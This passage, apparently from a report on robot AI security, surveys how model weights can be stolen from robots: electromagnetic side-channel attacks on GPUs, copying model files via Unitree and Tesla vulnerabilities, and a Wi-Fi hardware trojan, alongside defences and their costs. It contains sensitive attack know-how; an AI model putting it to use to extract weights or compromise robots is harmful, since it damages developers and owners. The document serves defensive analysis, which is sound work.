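
Robots that run large models on board use GPUs, which carry out thousands of operations at once, so most of the electromagnetic signal measured above the chip comes from operations the attacker isn't interested in.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked EfficientNet, an image classifier, running on an Nvidia Jetson Nano. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack used about 15 million electromagnetic traces collected over 10 days, and the attacker knew the architecture and chose the inputs. The attack covered the 864 weights of the first layer and the 288 weights of the second. Even the smallest EfficientNet has about 5 million weights.

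Two other conditions made the attack easier. Qaiss and colleagues explain that the network had random weights instead of trained ones. The experiment also used the true values of all earlier weights when recovering each new one, so a mistake could not affect the next guess. A real attacker would not have those values. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attack reconstructed the parameters "with high accuracy", but this therefore holds only for these two layers under these conditions.

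In March 2026, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues published a much more efficient attack in *Kraken*. They measured a Jetson Orin Nano, a newer relative of the same computer, while it ran a two-layer image network on its Tensor Cores, the matrix multiplication units that modern networks rely on. They recovered all 288 of the first layer's 8-bit integer weights and did not attack the second layer.

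The improvement came from predicting the signal more accurately. *BarraCUDA* predicted the power use of one thread, a single stream of instructions. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and in this network each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. The sum of the predicted bit flips for all 16 matched the measured signal much better. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, both far below 15 million. For one weight, combining measurements from three moments when the chip used it reduced the number to just over 10,000.

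The attacker again had to know the architecture and choose the inputs. Each stored result depended on four weights, or 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result, leaving 256 possibilities.

They also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a desktop RTX 4090, with an antenna 100 cm away behind glass. The attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and searched 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. Information about the weights evidently reaches the antenna, but the researchers call the attack impractical.

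### Why a whole network is harder

These results cover one weight or at most two layers, except the approximate copies of small networks in *CSI Neural Network*. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues tested whether CPA could recover a complete trained network. Three of them, Horváth, Batina and Yarom, had also worked on *BarraCUDA*, so the criticism comes partly from people who made the earlier claims.

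The study gave the attacker simulated, noise-free traces, each containing the exact number of set or flipped bits after every multiplication. The main target was a trained network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights that classified small colour images with 84.45% accuracy. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly, whereas an attacker under the same ideal conditions can recover a complete AES cipher key from fewer than ten.

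Much of the difference comes from rounding to 16-bit numbers, which is coarser for large values. Suppose the input is 1, the partial sum is 9 and the true weight is 0.5. The next representable weight is about 0.5005. Near 9.5, the chip can store only values about 0.008 apart, so both weights give a total of 9.5. If the partial sum had been zero, the two weights would have given different totals.

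The researchers call this a collision. For the first weight in a sum, the right value and a neighbouring one collided for about a quarter of the inputs. For the second weight, the rate was about half, and it approached 100% for weights late in long sums, where the running total is usually larger. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed so that a small change in the key changes many bits of the result.

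Weights in deep layers are also harder to recover because their inputs vary less from one image to the next. A classifier reduces thousands of different pictures to a few labels, so it discards differences that CPA needs. If an input to a weight is always zero, for example, the weight never affects the partial sum, and no number of traces will reveal it.

The random networks in earlier experiments were poor substitutes for trained ones. When the researchers drew weights from between −5 and 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, outputs from the fourth layer onwards were too large for 16-bit numbers. With the usual starting weights for training, the outputs shrank towards zero. In both cases, recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer. Recovery worked much further into the trained network, and worked better with real images than with random pixels.

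The researchers also improved the attack by choosing, for each weight in a convolutional layer, the position in the image with the greatest variety of inputs. This helped them copy a larger network, VGG-11, which the attack had failed to copy from a fixed position even with 40,000 traces.

### Errors that disappear

When an attacker recovers weights in order, one early mistake seems likely to ruin everything recovered after it. In an earlier, simpler simulation, Horváth and colleagues treated recovery errors as random changes to all the weights. They found that networks with more layers lost more accuracy when the recovered weights were inexact.

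Qaiss and colleagues instead followed the errors that an attack produces. They changed one weight in a 576-weight sum by the smallest possible amount. In more than 80% of cases, rounding removed the difference from the partial sum within a few further additions. ReLU activations also remove errors, because they turn every negative number, right or wrong, into zero. Convolutions added errors, because each output combines many inputs, any of which may be wrong.

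So a copy can work well with many weights slightly wrong. The researchers measured how many noise-free traces they needed before the copy classified images as accurately as the victim:

| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Traces for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

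The figure of 5,000 is for the Hamming-distance model. With the Hamming-weight model, the same network took 20,000.

A network's depth affects the difficulty of the attack far more than its size does. VGG-11 has nearly 18 times as many weights as the small network but took only four times as many traces. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and the attack failed at its second-last layer even with 200,000 traces. That attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which the researchers price at more than $5,000. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

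Some mistakes, such as reversed signs, don't average out. If all the inputs to a layer are zero or positive, a set of weights and the same set with every sign reversed produce almost the same bit counts. In the small network, such a reversal made the copy consistently wrong about one class of image. The attacker can detect the reversal with a few labelled images and switch the signs back. In a deeper layer, a wrong sign shows up as unusually poor correlations in the next layer.

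### Adding noise

Real traces are noisy, so Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to each simulated bit count. With a standard deviation of 4, copying the small network took about 200,000 traces, compared with 5,000 without noise. With a standard deviation of 8, it took about 400,000, and with 16, 800,000 were not enough.

To find out how noisy a real measurement is, they recreated the *BarraCUDA* experiment in simulation, again giving the attacker the true values of earlier weights. With a noise standard deviation of 850, they recovered 86% of the first-layer weights and 76% of the second-layer weights from 12.24 million traces, which they describe as consistent with the original results. They then kept the same noise but removed the favourable conditions, using a trained EfficientNet, real images and the attacker's own guesses for earlier weights. The attack recovered only 33.9%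 of first-layer weights and 1.74% of second-layer weights exactly.

A rough calculation shows why more than ten million traces weren't enough for one layer. If the bit count typically varies by about 2 between inputs, the right guess has a correlation of about 2/850, or 0.0024. With 12.24 million traces, chance produces correlations of about 0.0003. The right guess is therefore easy to distinguish from an unrelated one, but not from a neighbouring weight that gives nearly the same bit counts.

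The noise estimate comes from a single older experiment, and *Kraken* showed that a better model of the GPU greatly reduces the number of traces needed. The simulated attack used only one position in the image for each weight, so it missed the gain from combining several moments in a trace. Better measurements could therefore make the first layers much easier to recover than these percentages suggest. They would not solve the problem of depth, which appeared even without noise.

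Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer weights may also be easier to recover. They tested only 16-bit floating-point numbers, while the 288 weights in *Kraken* were integers. This gap matters for robots because developers often convert models to 8-bit integers to fit them on a small computer.

### Does an attacker need every weight?

*Kraken* cites low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in response to the objection that large models have too many weights to recover. Many developers fine-tune a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the addition might be the product of a 2,048 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 2,048 matrix. The attacker then has to find 65,536 unknown weights instead of 4.2 million.

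This is a good argument when the robot's owner adapted a downloaded VLA, but later layers are still harder to recover. The additions are usually spread over many layers, and the input to a late layer depends on all the earlier ones. The attacker can estimate that input from the public model, but the estimate gets worse as the effects of fine-tuning build up from layer to layer.

The owner may merge the additions into the original weights to save time. The chip then never multiplies by the thin matrices separately, so the attacker must measure the merged weights and subtract the public ones. Suppose fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.500 to 0.503. A measurement accurate to 1% can't detect that change, although it would be enough to approximate an unknown weight. An approximate copy of a merged model might therefore contain little more than the public model the attacker already had.

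The other reply is that a copy only needs to work, and Qaiss and colleagues partly agree. They also found that an attack can be useful even if it recovers only some of the layers. The attacker can usually tell where recovery fails, because the best guess no longer stands out from the rest. The attacker can then keep the layers before that point, replace the others with untrained ones and fine-tune the whole network. For all three image networks, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data this took. Someone copying a robot's model could do the same with recordings of the victim robot's actions, but recovering the early layers of many VLAs would save little, because those layers come from public vision models.

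### Combining queries with a signal

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026) extended equation solving beyond fully connected networks. Qaiss and colleagues explain that this attack used electromagnetic measurements to tell whether individual ReLU neurons were active, rather than to read the weights from the signal.

A neuron is either active or inactive, so its state is easier to detect than a weight. Detecting the state also lets an attacker find the critical points that equation solving relies on, which are the inputs where a neuron switches. For example, with x₂ = 0, a neuron that calculates max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is inactive at x₁ = 0 and active at x₁ = 1. Halving that interval ten times locates the switch at x₁ = 0.5, to within about 0.001. The same search along x₂, with x₁ = 0, gives 1.5. The neuron switches at a third of the distance along x₁, so its weight for x₁ is three times as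 large.

The attack works even when the network returns only a final label instead of numerical output. The signal also shows on which side the neuron is active, which determines the sign. Because the attacker can observe neurons one at a time, they can split one large problem into many small ones.

On a robot, the attacker would still need a probe on the chip and precise control of the inputs. The method also relies on neurons that switch off completely, so it doesn't directly apply to networks with smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU.

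### What it would take on a robot

These experiments targeted small test networks, image classifiers and one language model. A robot's policy differs from these networks in some ways that make the attack easier and others that make it harder.

A VLA's first layer is exposed because it multiplies camera pixels, which the attacker can log or replace. It is also much larger than the layers in the experiments. If it turns patches of 14 × 14 colour pixels into 1,152 numbers (sizes chosen for illustration), it has about 677,000 weights, and dozens of layers follow. The written instruction is less useful to the attacker because, as *Kraken* explains, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each word, and an outsider can't set those numbers to zero. Some VLAs also produce actions by refining random numbers. Unless the attacker can learn or control those random numbers, CPA can't start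 in that part of the network, because its inputs are unknown.

Collecting 15 million traces would take 87 days at two calls a second, but an attacker with the computer on a bench can shorten this by running the model as fast as the chip allows. Each call also uses the same weight once for every image patch, so the attacker can reduce the number of calls by combining the measurements from those uses.

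A legged robot's walking controller looks like a more realistic target. It might have only four layers of weights, and at 50 calls a second it would produce 200,000 traces in 67 minutes. If it runs on a slow processor, the noise may be closer to that in the microcontroller experiments than in the GPU ones. Normal walking would also produce realistic inputs, which worked better than random ones for image networks, although consecutive readings resemble one another. This is inference, since the published experiments did not include such a controller.

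### Masking, shuffling and shielding

Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random parts. Suppose the input is 13 and the chip counts modulo 256, so it starts again from 0 after 255. The chip picks a random number, such as 200, and splits the input into 200 and 69, which add up to 269, or 13 modulo 256. It multiplies both parts by a weight of 3 and gets 88 and 207, which add up to 39 modulo 256, the same as 13 × 3. The parts change on every run, so an attacker can't learn anything about the weight from the power used for one of them.

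Masking with two parts doubles the number of multiplications. The computation may take less than twice as long if the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, because it can use each weight for both parts. Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU's output, for example, depends on whether the total is positive, which neither part alone shows. Kurian and colleagues explain that effective masking needs specially built circuits, which rules it out for a finished robot with a standard processor. An attacker can also combine the signals from both parts, though this requires more traces.

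Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If a multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, it happens at the moment the attacker examines in only one trace in 16. The correlation falls to about a sixteenth, so the attacker needs about 256 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all 16 moments reduces that to about 16 times as many. Kurian and colleagues point out that shuffling depends on the processor doing one multiplication after another. It could suit a walking controller on a microcontroller, but a GPU or a TPU does many multiplications at once.

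They measured high costs for their own Edge TPU defence, the random choice between several versions of each layer:

| Network | Versions | Layers protected | Time per call | Model size | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | both | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 2.3 times | +0.6 points |
| Digit classifier | 8 | both | 2.2 → 11.3 ms | 4.3 times | −0.5 points |
| Small colour-image classifier | 2 | all | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 2.1 times | −0.5 points |
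| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S | 3 | first two | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

Protecting two layers of EfficientNet more than tripled its response time. A VLA that takes 304 ms per call would need almost a second if it slowed by the same factor. A walking controller that took as long as the digit classifier would still finish within the 20 ms available at 50 calls a second. Kurian and colleagues expect a smaller slowdown on processors that can skip the unused versions.

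To measure the remaining leakage, they compared traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. The test gives a t-score, and a score above 4.5 usually counts as evidence of leakage. With two versions and 100,000 traces, the highest score in the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101. In the first layer it fell only from 155 to 152. They attribute this to leakage from the input, which their defence doesn't hide.

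Using eight versions trained to differ strongly brought the t-scores for most of the second layer below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above. The first layer still reached 42. But the researchers used only 20,000 traces for this test, and t-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, the same leakage would raise the first layer's score to about 94. A low score therefore means only that leakage is hard to detect with that many traces, and a patient attacker can collect more. The test also doesn't measure how many weights an attacker could recover.

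Shielding doesn't slow the computer down. According to *Kraken*, a metal enclosure would stop the attack through glass, but an attacker who has the robot can open the enclosure and put a probe on the chip. This is fairly easy on the Jetson Orin Nano, whose silicon is exposed once the cooler is removed. Shielding also doesn't hide the current the computer draws from its power supply. It therefore protects a robot in a public place from someone nearby with an antenna, but does little against a customer who has the tools to take the robot apart.

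## Taking model files off the robot

Someone who can open a robot and attach a probe can usually reach its storage too. Copying the model file is much quicker than working out the weights from probe measurements, and the file contains every weight exactly. The thief has to get past access controls and perhaps encryption, but once the file is readable, no mathematics is needed to recover the weights.

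### What there is to copy

A policy can be a small file in a common format. Hugging Face's *ProtoMotions GTP* page offers a network for download that makes the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, follow a given movement such as walking. The network file is 22 MB, enough for about 5.5 million weights at 4 bytes each. It uses ONNX, an exchange format that stores the architecture along with the weights, so a thief who copied a private policy in this format would have both.

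A second file lists the joint order, controller gains and timing. The network is hard to use without this file because its outputs are numbers in a fixed order, and a thief who confuses the knee with the hip would send each joint the other's command.

Copying the 6 GB VLA from the earlier example takes 16 minutes over a 50-megabit connection and one minute over a cable that carries 100 MB per second.

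### From update package to accelerator

Suppose the developer improves the packing robot's on-board VLA and sends the new version to every warehouse. The table shows the file's path from the update to the chip that runs it. "Root" means full administrative rights on the robot's computer.

| Where the model is | Who can read it there | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Update package | Anyone who obtains the package from the download service, a robot or another customer | Plain or encrypted, depending on the developer |
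| Storage | Software with root access, or a technician who reads the storage chip directly | Plain or encrypted |
| Main memory | The program that runs the model, and software with root access | Normally decrypted, in the layout that the program uses |
| Accelerator | Its driver, its manufacturer, or someone who taps the link to a separate card | Decrypted, possibly rearranged and in pieces |

A robot's owner can easily get to its storage. The G1 has a 32 GB storage chip and exposed debugging connectors, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025). A longer report on the same robot, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), describes extracting the complete filesystem from production hardware. That would include any model files stored there, whether or not they were encrypted. However, Mayoral-Vilches lists the robot's programs, services,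 encryption and network traffic as the subjects of the study, but not its neural networks.

The last row of the table matters most for robots with a separate graphics card. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on models that run on phones and other small devices. It describes the Hermes attack, which recorded unencrypted traffic on the link between the processor and the card and used it to recover the whole model, including its weights. On a Jetson, which has no such link, a thief would read the shared memory instead.

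### Encryption and the key

Encrypting the stored model file works well against someone who removes the storage chip and doesn't have the key. But a robot that has to start without a network connection must carry everything it needs to decrypt its own model. If the key is in a program on the same chip, a thief can copy the program along with the model and take as long as needed to search it for the key.

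Unitree has made this mistake in several places. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes one in the set-up of the Go2, a four-legged robot. The phone app sends the robot the Wi-Fi password, encrypted with a key that is built into the app and identical for every Go2, so anyone who extracts the key from the app can decrypt any owner's set-up messages.

The G1 encrypts its configuration files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke the outer layer completely after finding its key in the robot's main service program, and confirmed that several G1s use the same key. The inner layer combines the data with a sequence of numbers calculated from a 32-bit starting value. There are only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to try them all, but the researchers broke this layer only in part because they had not fully worked out how the robot chooses the value. They don't report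 finding a policy's weights in these files.

They nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their main finding. If the comparison with other robots is right, the average maker protects its files even less.

Giving every robot its own key would prevent a thief who breaks into one robot from exposing the files of all the others. This helps less when every robot has the same model, since the thief can get it by breaking into any one of them. Customer-specific fine-tuning benefits more because each customer's weights are different.

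Update packages can expose a model before it reaches a robot. CVE-2026-1442, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, concerns the packages that Unitree sends to its robots. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from AHA!, the security group that assigned the number, explains that the robot calculates each package's encryption key from a number in the package and constants in its own update program. Anyone who knows both can decrypt a package, change it and encrypt it again.

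The robot accepts the result because it checks only that the package has the right format and encryption. Each package has a checksum, which detects accidental damage, but no digital signature, which only Unitree could create. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists all of Unitree's current products as apparently affected as of 26 February 2026. According to the record, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered package onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

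AHA! published the flaw without notifying Unitree, which it accuses of past hostility to such reports, so the advisory lists no fix from the company. The advisory suggests signing the update packages, which would stop forged updates but wouldn't encrypt the packages, so a thief could still read them. The flaw gives access to any models that Unitree distributes in these packages, though neither the advisory nor the official record describes anyone extracting one.

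Hiding the decryption key well doesn't protect a model once it is in memory. The accelerator can't ordinarily multiply by encrypted weights, so the program has to decrypt them first, and extra layers of encryption only affect how long it takes to start. Nayan and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ModelXtractor, that found decrypted models in the memory of running phone apps, even when the developer had used three layers of encryption.

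Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, would avoid this step, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for practical use. They also describe MMGuard, a defence that adds an extra input to the network and makes the model give wrong answers unless the program supplies a secret number through that input. This stops a thief who has only the file, but one with root access could read the secret number from the program.

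### What compiling hides

Developers often compile a network for the robot's accelerator before shipping it. The compiler may merge layers, rearrange the weights to suit the chip, convert them to lower-precision numbers and drop the layers' names. Some tools also change the model's format. According to Nayan and colleagues, MACE turns a model into C++ code, and NCNN writes it in a binary format without any text.

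When a compiler merges layers, it can permanently destroy details of the original model. For example, if one layer calculates 0.6x and the next multiplies the result by 2 and divides it by 3, the compiler can replace both with 0.4x. A thief who finds 0.4 can't tell which numbers produced it, but the robot moves the same way with either version.

Conversion to 8-bit integers also removes information. With a step of 0.01, the compiler stores a weight of 0.503 as 50, which stands for 0.50. The thief can't recover the missing 0.003, but the robot uses 0.50 too, so the stolen copy works as well as the robot's own model. The loss matters more to a thief who wants to keep training the model, because training makes many small changes that 8-bit numbers are too coarse to hold.

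A competitor that steals a compiled model may not need to undo the compilation. Nvidia's compiled models normally run only on the type of GPU they were built for, with matching software, but the competitor can buy the same computer. It can then query the model without fees or rate limits and train an uncompiled student model on the outputs.

Compilation therefore only slows someone who wants to study or adapt the network, and it barely hinders someone who just wants to run it. The thief still has to know what the inputs and outputs mean. Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker may have to work this out from the surrounding program. On a robot, a settings file like the one for the G1 network could contain much of this information.

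### What happened with phone apps

The best measurements of how well developers protect model files come from phones. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps published from 2020 onwards and found about 16,500 models in them. Only about 3,000 were unique, because many apps contained the same models. They then tried published extraction tools.

| Tool and method | What they tested | Result |
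|---|---|---|
| ModelXray: unpack the app and copy the file | All the models | Readable file for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones |
| ModelXtractor: search memory while the app runs | 10 encrypted models | No complete, usable model |
| DeepSniffer: infer the layers from memory activity | The original study's models and models from the apps | Worked on the former, failed on the latter |
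| DeepSteal: infer weights by causing memory errors | Models from the apps | Could not run, because it supported only outdated architectures |
| ML-Doctor: train a student on the answers | 8 models from the apps, then the original set-up | Loaded none of the 8; reached 92–94% accuracy in the original set-up |

The simplest method was by far the most successful, and it needed no decryption because the developers had not protected the files. The two percentages for ModelXray correspond to about 8,000 copies in apps of about 1,000 unique models, so each unprotected model appeared in about eight apps on average, compared with about four for the protected ones. This would make sense if many of the unprotected models came from public libraries, in which case some were not really secret. The percentages measure poor protection more than valuable thefts.

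Nayan and colleagues extracted no models from memory, but this does not show that encryption kept the models safe there. They found only 27 unique encrypted models in formats that ModelXtractor can handle, and chose 10 at random. Some apps blocked the tool. Others never ran the model, or first required a phone number from a certain country or an account at a local bank. The tool also had trouble telling where a model began and ended in memory, because it searches for labels that only certain formats use.

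Some of these obstacles don't apply to robots. The packing robot loads its policy whenever it starts work, so an attacker doesn't have to open a bank account to trigger loading. An unusual compiled format would still be an obstacle. The first method may work less often on robots because their software may be available only to buyers, while anyone can download a phone app from a store. The study has no comparable count of robot models, so the 34% and 49% shouldn't be used as estimates for robots.

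### Breaking into a running robot

In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. One used CVE-2026-76639, a flaw in the robot's chatbot service, which accepted uploaded files with almost no checks. An attacker on the robot's network could use the flaw to run a program as root.

An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth and needs no pairing. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.7. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function.

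Unitree had tried to protect the key that this attack needed. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the robot gave out the key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account without checking that they owned the robot, so moving decryption off the robot did not keep the key from attackers.

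According to the Russian magazine Хакер, both attacks gave full control of the computer that runs the camera, speaker and motors, and Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also made one compromised G1 attack another over Bluetooth, but he tried this with only two robots in the same room.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his reports. The check stopped strangers from obtaining the key to someone else's robot through the cloud. But *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that, as of 27 August, owners could still recover the keys to their own robots. This does little harm to an owner's privacy, but it is a serious problem for keeping a model secret, because dishonest customers are among the most likely thieves. Хакер reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws in the robot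 itself, but had not said whether any public firmware contained them.

Laflamme warned that an attacker could replace or tamper with the robot's ResNet image networks. Software with root access can normally read any file it can replace, so he could have copied the networks too, though neither Paganini nor Хакер reports that he did. A customer's own VLA might run on a separate computer inside the robot, and root access to the motor computer would not automatically give access to it.

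Similar flaws had been found before. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers one in the Bluetooth set-up of the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 that also gave root access. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao, described using a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Qu and colleagues also worked through programs that Unitree had obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read, and changed them to unlock movements that the company had disabled on cheaper robots. They don't claim in their summary to have copied a network's weights. Still, a developer who relies on obfuscation to hide a key or a model format should expect a determined team to get through it.

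### Tesla's driving computer

A thief can also attack the hardware that controls which software may run. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented such an attack on the Autopilot computer in Tesla's cars. They used voltage glitching, which briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. A well-timed glitch can make the chip skip a security check as it starts up.

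The researchers obtained root access and reported that they could extract code and user data. They also recovered cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. Root access would also let someone copy the driving networks, but the researchers did not report obtaining a working copy.

Their attack required physical access, electronic equipment and considerable skill. Most passers-by couldn't carry it out, but a competitor could buy a car or robot to attack. Such weaknesses are also harder to fix than the missing check in Unitree's cloud service, because a software update can't change how an existing chip reacts to a drop in voltage. At best, an update can add more checks for a thief to get past.

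### A leak built into the chip

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack in which the robot transmits its own weights. The attacker is the company that designs or manufactures the robot's chip, or someone working with it. The company adds a small hidden circuit, called a hardware trojan, that reads the weights from the chip's memory and mixes them into the robot's Wi-Fi signal.

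Every Wi-Fi frame begins with a fixed pattern, which an ordinary receiver uses to find the start of the frame and then discards. In the type of Wi-Fi used for the attack, part of this pattern consists of 12 tones. The trojan uses eight of them to send one byte, making a tone 15% weaker to send a 1 and leaving it unchanged to send a 0. The thief's receiver reads the byte by comparing these tones with the other four. Weakening tones by 15% caused no measurable increase in an ordinary receiver's errors.

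A full frame carries 1,500 bytes of normal data. Sending it and waiting for the acknowledgement takes about 322 microseconds, so one hidden byte per frame gives about 3,105 bytes per second. The first three rows below come from Barbaza and colleagues, and the last two apply the same rate to the model sizes used earlier.

| Model | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 8-bit | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
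| Small object detector (YOLO11n) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Image classifier (MobileNetV3-Large) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Walking controller, 191,000 weights | 0.76 MB | about 4 minutes |
| VLA, 3 billion weights | 6 GB | about 22 days |

These times are for a robot that transmits constantly. If it sends only 1 megabit per second in full frames, the hidden channel carries about 83 bytes per second. Sending out the walking controller then takes about two and a half hours, and sending out the VLA takes more than two years.

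Poor reception also makes the theft take longer. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and a single copy was enough for every model. Near the minimum signal strength for fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, which ruined every model except the 8-bit digit classifier. The thief can correct these errors by collecting several copies and taking the majority value for each bit. Nine copies reduced the error rate to less than one in 100 million, but would raise the time for MobileNetV3-Large to nearly 18 hours.

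Barbaza and colleagues demonstrated the radio channel on real hardware, but not the complete theft. Their programmable board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The attack also assumes that the thief knows the architecture, stays within Wi-Fi range and finds all the weights in memory on a chip that also contains the radio circuits. A VLA of several gigabytes is normally stored in separate memory chips, and the accelerator fetches it piece by piece, so a trojan would have to capture each piece as it passed. In robots with a separate Wi-Fi chip, the trojan would also need a hidden path from the accelerator to that chip.

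Encrypting the storage wouldn't help, because the trojan reads the weights after decryption. An owner would also struggle to find the circuit, because it increased the use of the board's logic by about one percentage point and the owner has no clean chip for comparison. Barbaza and colleagues mention a neural network that can detect such altered signals, but expect it to be unreliable against a new design. A wired connection would remove the Wi-Fi channel, but it suits a fixed packing arm better than a walking robot. For most owners, this attack is a less pressing concern than the ordinary software flaws found in so many robots.

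### Protection on the robot and its cost

Secure boot prevents the robot from starting altered software. The processor contains a fixed key, or a fingerprint of one, and uses it to check the signature on the first program. That program checks the next, and so on. Nvidia supports this on its Jetson Orin computers, but the robot maker has to turn it on by permanently setting fuses in the chip. The checks make start-up longer but don't slow down the policy afterwards. A genuine signature shows where a program came from but not whether it contains mistakes, so secure boot would not have stopped attacks like those on the G1, which exploited mistakes in the maker's own software while it was running.

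A key stored in hardware is harder to copy than one in a file. The chip that holds the key can use it to decrypt the storage without revealing it to ordinary programs, and Jetson Orin supports this. An attacker who removes the storage chip from the robot then can't decrypt the model from that chip alone. But an attacker with root access can let the robot decrypt the file as usual and copy the result, without learning the key.

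Decrypting a model takes little time. Nayan and colleagues measured AES, a standard encryption method, on a Pixel 6 phone. The phone decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds and a 1,340 MB model in less than 10 seconds. At that rate, a 6 GB VLA would take less than 45 seconds each time the robot starts. The robot works offline as long as the key is stored on board. If the model owner's server has to release the key at every start, the owner can refuse a stolen robot, but an honest customer can't restart during a network failure.

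A developer can also protect the decrypted weights with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the main operating system can't read, even with root access. Many Arm-based processors have one, including those in Jetson computers. Nayan and colleagues warn that TEEs usually have little memory and run networks slowly, often without using the GPU.

This is a serious limit for a large VLA. The 4.8 trillion operations in the earlier example took 96 ms on a fast accelerator, but would take 24 seconds on processor cores running 200 billion per second. The walking controller is a much better fit because it takes up less than 1 MB and needs only about 382,000 operations per call. Even a core limited to 1 billion per second could finish those in 0.4 ms. Entering and leaving the TEE adds some delay, but the controller has 20 ms per call. A robot maker could therefore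 hide a small walking policy this way with hardware it probably already has.

Splitting the work between the TEE and the GPU is a compromise. ShadowNet, one of the systems in the review, runs the large multiplications on the GPU with disguised weights and reverses the disguise inside the TEE. In a simplified example, the true weights are 3 and 1 and the secret factor is 4, so the GPU receives 12 and 4. For the inputs 2 and 1, it returns 28, which the TEE divides by 4 to get the correct answer, 7. A single factor would protect the weights poorly because a thief could still see their 3-to-1 ratio, so ShadowNet uses a more complicated transformation and adds random noise.

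Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's published results on three small image networks, using an emulated TEE. They couldn't test it on the models from their app collection, and they found it very laborious to set up, since they had to write separate programs to run inside and outside the TEE. A VLA would need the same work on a much larger scale, and each switch between the TEE and the GPU would delay every call further.

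Confidential GPU computing extends the protected area to the graphics processor, so the GPU can use the true weights while the rest of the machine can't read them. Nvidia introduced it on the H100, a data-centre card, and Jetson Orin doesn't have it. For now it mainly helps developers who rent servers and don't trust the company that runs them. The robot then has to stay online, as with any hosted model.

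The remaining option is to keep part of the model off the robot. The easiest place to divide the system is between the planner and the policy. If the connection to the planner fails, the packing robot can finish its current step and wait. Moving the planner off the robot protects its prompt from someone who copies the robot's disk, but the policy is still on that disk.

Splitting the VLA between the robot and a server can be slower than running all of it on the server, and it gives the robot more to compute. Suppose the robot computes the early layers and sends the server the result, 800 tokens with 2,048 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that is 3.3 MB, which takes about 520 ms to send over a 50-megabit-per-second connection. Sending three compressed camera images of 50 KB each would take 24 ms. The developer would have to compress the intermediate numbers heavily to avoid the longer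 wait.

A thief who controls such a robot can also record everything it exchanges with the server and use the recordings to train a replacement for the missing layers. This is easier than copying the whole model from its answers, since the thief already has the early layers. The developer therefore gains most if the robot holds only layers that a competitor could download anyway, and the server holds the layers with the developer's private training.

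## Taking model files from the developer

Keeping private layers on a server protects them from someone who takes the robot apart, but not from a hacker who breaks into the server or an employee who can already log in. The developer also has its own copy of every model installed on its robots, usually in a more useful form.

### Where the copies are

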